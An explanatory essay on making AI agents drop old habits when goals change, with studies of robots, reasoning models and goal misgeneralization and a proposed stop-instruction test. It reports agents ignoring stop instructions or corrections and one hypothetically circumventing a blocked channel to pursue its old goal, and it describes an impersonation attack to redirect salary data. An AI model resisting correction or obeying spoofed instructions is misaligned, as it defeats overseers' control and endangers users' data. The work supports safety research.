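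Inferring a goal from rewards takes experience, so an office agent that worked this way might have to send some unwanted reports first. An instruction avoids this delay only if the agent has learned to use it. Suppose the agent sends the report with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = h + wg. The agent's general tendency to send is h, and w is the weight it gives the instruction. The value of g is 1 for an instruction to send, −1 for an instruction to stop and 0 for no instruction. Both h and w start at zero.

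If every training episode has the instruction to send, each reward raises h and w equally, because raising either has the same effect. When x reaches 4, both are 2. If half of the episodes have the instruction to stop, the changes to h cancel out and only w grows.

| Instructions in training | h | w | Sends when told to send | Sends with no instruction | Sends when told to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
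| Always to send | 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Half to send, half to stop | 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

A language model has already learned what "stop" means, so it would start out giving the instruction more weight. Rewarding it only for sending could still build a tendency to send even when told to stop.

More recent evidence comes from robots that receive camera images and written instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three robot models with and without their instructions. The arrangement of objects was enough to identify most of the tasks, but one set had ten tasks in the same scene. The table shows how often the robots succeeded.

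| Model | With instructions, all tasks | Without, where the scene identified the task | Without, where ten tasks shared a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 89% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 65% | 10% |
| π0 | 94% | 23% | 3% |

Guessing the task from the scene is harmless until someone wants a different task done there. When researchers gave π0.5 a new task in a familiar scene, it completed the new task 13 per cent of the time and the old one 61 per cent.

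Training has to pair the same situation with different goals. *CAST* (2025) describes a robot dataset with added alternative instructions. Training on it doubled success when extra objects made several tasks possible and the robot could no longer infer its task from the image.

The alternatives an agent learns should include doing nothing. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that a new instruction could direct a robot controlled by π0.5 to a different object, but the robot often grasped something even when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there. Similarly, an office agent could learn to send its report to a different person on request without learning to hold the report back.

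Fang and colleagues also found a way to give instructions more influence without collecting new demonstrations. Their system computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₀ is the movement without the instruction, a₁ is the movement with it, and ω sets the strength of the instruction's effect. If the arm would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 6 cm left with it, an ω of 2 makes it move 2 cm left. The better of two versions raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13 to 22 per cent and reduced how often it did the old task from 61 to 36 per cent. The robot still did the old task more often than the new one, and it had to compute two movements each time.

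The main drawback of varying the goal is the extra training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows mathematically that learning a policy that handles a wide range of goals implies learning how the environment works.

### Updating everything that depends on the old reward

The office agent collects figures at eight, drafts the report at nine and sends it at ten. If it learns only that sending is now worthless, it may still spend two hours every morning preparing a report it never sends. A planner avoids this only if its model contains the current reward. In the Local Change Adaptation tests, old experience kept PlaNet's and DreamerV2's reward models out of date.

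Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues overcame this with a method called local forgetting, which has four steps:

1. Early in training, the agent moves at random, and a neural network learns to represent situations as close together if a single action leads from one to the other.
2. After each new experience, the agent looks for stored experiences that started from nearby situations.
3. If it already has a set number of these, it deletes the oldest.
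4. It trains its model on what remains.

With a large ordinary store, DreamerV2 estimated the changed reward at about 2.5 when it was actually 1, so the old target still seemed better than the alternative, which was worth 2. With local forgetting, it got both rewards about right. In a simpler task, a planner with local forgetting needed about 30,000 stored experiences, while the best of the ordinary stores held 4.5 million and still did not let the agent adapt.

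For PlaNet and DreamerV2, the researchers removed outdated rewards but kept the record of how the arm had moved, because a change of goal makes the rewards wrong but doesn't change how the arm works.

Searching the store after every step takes time. The researchers tested the method only on changed rewards, in worlds that were easy to explore, and the robot arm's targets were about 25 actions away. If the layout of the world changed too, the agent would have to relearn which situations were close together.

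Local forgetting also relies on the agent experiencing the new reward. When somebody announces a change, the agent could instead immediately mark the affected rewards as out of date. An office agent that keeps written notes needs something similar, because 500 notes about successful deliveries could encourage it to make another delivery even after the goal has changed. Clearing its whole memory would remove those notes, but also information it needs for other work.

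### Letting an announcement start deliberation

An agent may have an up-to-date model and still not use it. This can happen under Keramati and colleagues' arbitration rule, which does not factor in announcements.

The remedy is to have the agent suspend the stored responses that served its old goal when an authorised person announces a new one, however confident it is in those responses. The agent then works out what to do. If it can't tell which responses are affected, it can suspend all of them for a while.

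This loses much less than deliberating all the time. In the earlier lever example, the agent would lose 20 by deliberating before each of 1,000 decisions, but only 0.2 if one announcement made it deliberate for just the next ten. But the suspension has to last as long as the stored response does. If the office agent's weights are fixed, ten o'clock will prompt the same action tomorrow, even if the agent deliberates once on the day of the announcement.

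The agent also needs to judge its options by the new goal. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that chooses among several fixed policies. It uses a learned world model to predict what each policy would do over the next few steps, scores the results against the current goal, and follows the best policy for that many steps. A new goal can therefore change the choice even if the policies stay the same. Following each choice for several steps is partly meant to prevent the system from switching too often, but it may also delay the response to a new goal.

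The same problem arises when practice has joined several actions into a sequence. If the office agent exports the figures, attaches them and sends the message as one unit, an instruction that arrives halfway through may come too late. The agent should at least check for new instructions just before any step it cannot undo, such as sending the message.

Current agents can change course partway through a task, but not reliably. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested six language models from 2025 on 165 web tasks, sending each agent a further message about 60 per cent of the way through. When the message corrected a mistake in the request, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. When the message added a requirement, success after 30 further actions ranged from about 23 per cent for Mistral Large 3 to 55 per cent for Claude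 Opus 4.5. The comparison runs never received the message, so the results do not separate failures caused by the interruption from those caused by the difficulty of the tasks.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) inserted corrections while models were reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when a correction came late. Many models treated the correction as doubtful and went on solving the original problem, despite instructions to expect updates. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that the update was from the user, removed the problem on easier mathematics but only reduced it on harder problems. Continuing with the correction usually took less computation than starting again.

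### Training on cases where the usual response is wrong

Deliberation will not help much if the agent has never learned what to do instead. In ordinary training, a rare exception has little effect on the average reward. Suppose the agent should stop on one training morning in 1,000, and it gets a reward of 1 for acting correctly and 0 otherwise. An agent that always sends the report averages 0.999, so training may end before it learns to stop.

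Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose to train on the cases where the agent has most to gain. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a situation and the return that the agent gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

The agent that always sends has an average regret of 0.001, but its regret on the morning when it should stop is 1. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the situations where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret in them. The adversary would keep choosing mornings when the agent is told to stop until the agent obeyed.

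The researchers prove that ordinary training can end with an agent that has the wrong goal if the situations that would reveal the problem are no more common than the shortfall in reward allowed in training. They also prove that minimax regret training does not have this weakness. If it brings the agent's worst-case regret within 0.01 of the minimum, the agent will earn within 0.01 of the best possible return on any mix of the situations available to the adversary. This version of the proof assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in.

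In experiments comparing ordinary training with regret-based methods, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training mazes. With all the regret-based methods, the mouse learned to go to the cheese when it was elsewhere in only 1 per cent of the training mazes.

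These methods did not always work so well. In a harder game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return from the highest score so far, but the agent rarely got a high score by chance in the cases that mattered. The approach also requires a reliable reward in the unusual cases and a way to produce those cases. If none of the original training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, replaying them could not produce such cases, so the adversary had to be able to move the cheese. The experiments were about agents that learn the wrong goal, but the method should also work when goals change if the adversary can vary the instruction.

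An agent must be able to tell an exception from an ordinary case. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed robots' instructions or moved the objects, and found that the model π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69 per cent of 381 attempts. Sometimes it carried out another task it had learned in training, so it had not simply ignored the instruction. The researchers then trained robots on pairs of demonstrations that shared an instruction but had different layouts, which required different movements. With 400 demonstrations for each model, a real robot arm succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions when the training included these pairs, compared with 3 of 40 when it did not.

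One set of pairs reduced success on the original tasks from 94 to 24 per cent. In these pairs, the researchers had mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. An office agent's performance could drop in the same way if its training included mornings when it should not send the report but nothing it could read explained why.

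With reinforcement learning, the agent also has to try the exception and succeed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that learning depended on how attempts were divided among problems, as well as on the total number of attempts. With the same total, 9 of 10 training runs learned to switch tools when the model made 4 or 16 attempts at each problem, but only 1 of 10 did when it made 256. Repeating problems also helped. With four attempts each time, 6 of 10 runs learned the switch when every problem appeared once, and all 10 did when the model saw fewer problems 32 times each.

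Most runs learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine types of obstacle or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type but learned to use it there anyway. If the same holds for larger models, an office agent that practised stopping other tasks might also learn to stop sending this report. Training can also target repetition directly. *DeLoop* (2026) collected moments when agents had started repeating an action. A model preferred the action that would break the loop in 49.6 per cent of cases before training on such moments and in 69.2 per cent afterwards.

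### Testing the office agent before deployment

A developer can adapt the devaluation test to find out whether practice has made the agent harder to stop:

1. Train one copy of the agent until it reliably sends the report, perhaps for 20 deliveries, and train an identical copy for 500.
2. Fix the weights and run each copy many times on an ordinary morning. In half of the runs, an authorised manager tells the agent to stop sending the report. In the other half, the manager sends an unrelated message.
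3. Use a simulated email system that accepts messages but returns no replies or complaints, since these could also prompt the agent to stop.
4. Count how often each copy sends the report, and how often it sends another report that people still want.

The other report shows whether the agent has understood what to stop. An agent that stops sending everything has failed in a different way.

Each run should start with no record of earlier deliveries. The developer can then repeat the test with those records in the agent's context, to separate their influence from that of the weights. It also helps to ask the agent for its current instructions, and to block the usual mailing list while leaving an unfamiliar way to share the report. The likely causes and remedies depend on the pattern of results:

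| Result after the instruction to stop | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only the copy with 500 deliveries keeps sending, and it can state the instruction | A habit strengthened by practice | Let the instruction start deliberation, and train on more cases of stopping |
| Both copies keep sending, and neither can state the instruction | The agent does not take in the instruction | Check how it receives instructions, and vary them in training |
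| The agent sends only when its context includes the old records | It is continuing a pattern in its context | Mark the records as out of date |
| The agent stops using the mailing list but shares the report another way | It still pursues the old goal | Train on cases where the old and new goals conflict |
| Both copies stop, and still send the other report | No failure in these conditions | Change the wording, timing and surroundings, and test again |

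The test resembles the one Schulz and Scheuber propose for studying compulsion, but it does not involve silencing part of the network. It therefore gives weaker evidence about the cause, though a developer can still use it to find that the agent is not ready.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If the agent sends no unwanted reports in 100 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean seven or eight unwanted reports in a year of 250 working days. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The developer should also test giving the instruction while the agent is preparing the report, because an agent that obeys an earlier instruction may not obey one given after it has started.

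### Habits worth keeping

Having the agent reconsider its goal before every action would be slow and might not improve its decisions. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) had DreamerV3 do extra computation at every step to refine its estimate of the current situation. On a navigation task, the average score was 0.68 without the extra computation and 0.66 with it. In the 4 per cent of episodes where the ordinary agent scored below zero, the extra computation raised the average from −0.20 to 0.61, but it often lowered scores where the agent was already doing well. Some of the gain may come from selecting the ordinary agent's worst episodes, since another attempt would often go better even without the extra computation.

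An agent that changes its goal easily is also easier to misuse. Somebody could pretend to be the head of sales and email the office agent, asking it to send the report to a new address. Wu and colleagues' remedy for doubt, a sentence vouching for the update, could make this worse because it might work equally well when the update is false. An agent should check where an instruction comes from, and check more carefully when a mistake could do more harm.

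Suppose needlessly pausing the report for an hour does 1 unit of harm, and sending it after a genuine request to stop does 20. If p is the probability that the request is genuine, the agent should pause when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 5 per cent. Now suppose the request is to send the report to a new address, checking also does 1 unit of harm, and sending salaries to an impostor does 200. The agent should check unless it is more than 99.5 per cent sure that the request is genuine. The same agent can therefore stop on weak evidence and still require strong evidence before it redirects the report.

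Some responses should not depend on the current goal. If the office agent deliberated about every request to stop, it might conclude that finishing the report would serve its goal better. It should automatically pause when an authorised person tells it to, and automatically refuse to send salaries outside the company. Habits are useful in these cases because they do not respond to the value of their outcomes, so nobody can talk the agent out of them by offering a more attractive outcome. The choice of report, recipients, format and schedule should follow the current goal.

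Automatic safeguards can become outdated too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that behaviours chosen for today's language models may persist in later ones, partly because developers train new models on the outputs of old ones and partly because companies and users come to rely on those behaviours. It suggests honesty and impartiality as behaviours likely to remain good in many futures.

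Corrigibility, or willingness to accept human correction, is more disputed. Many people would want it to be permanent, but Forethought argues that absolute corrigibility could be harmful if a small group gained control of powerful AI. This objection is weaker for an office agent that has to stop sending a report, since a mistaken pause does little damage.

Forethought recommends preparing for changes in important behaviours by creating the training data, training environments and tests in advance. For the office agent, a manager's message should be enough to cancel a report. The rule against sending salary data outside the company should change only after the developer has retrained and retested the agent.
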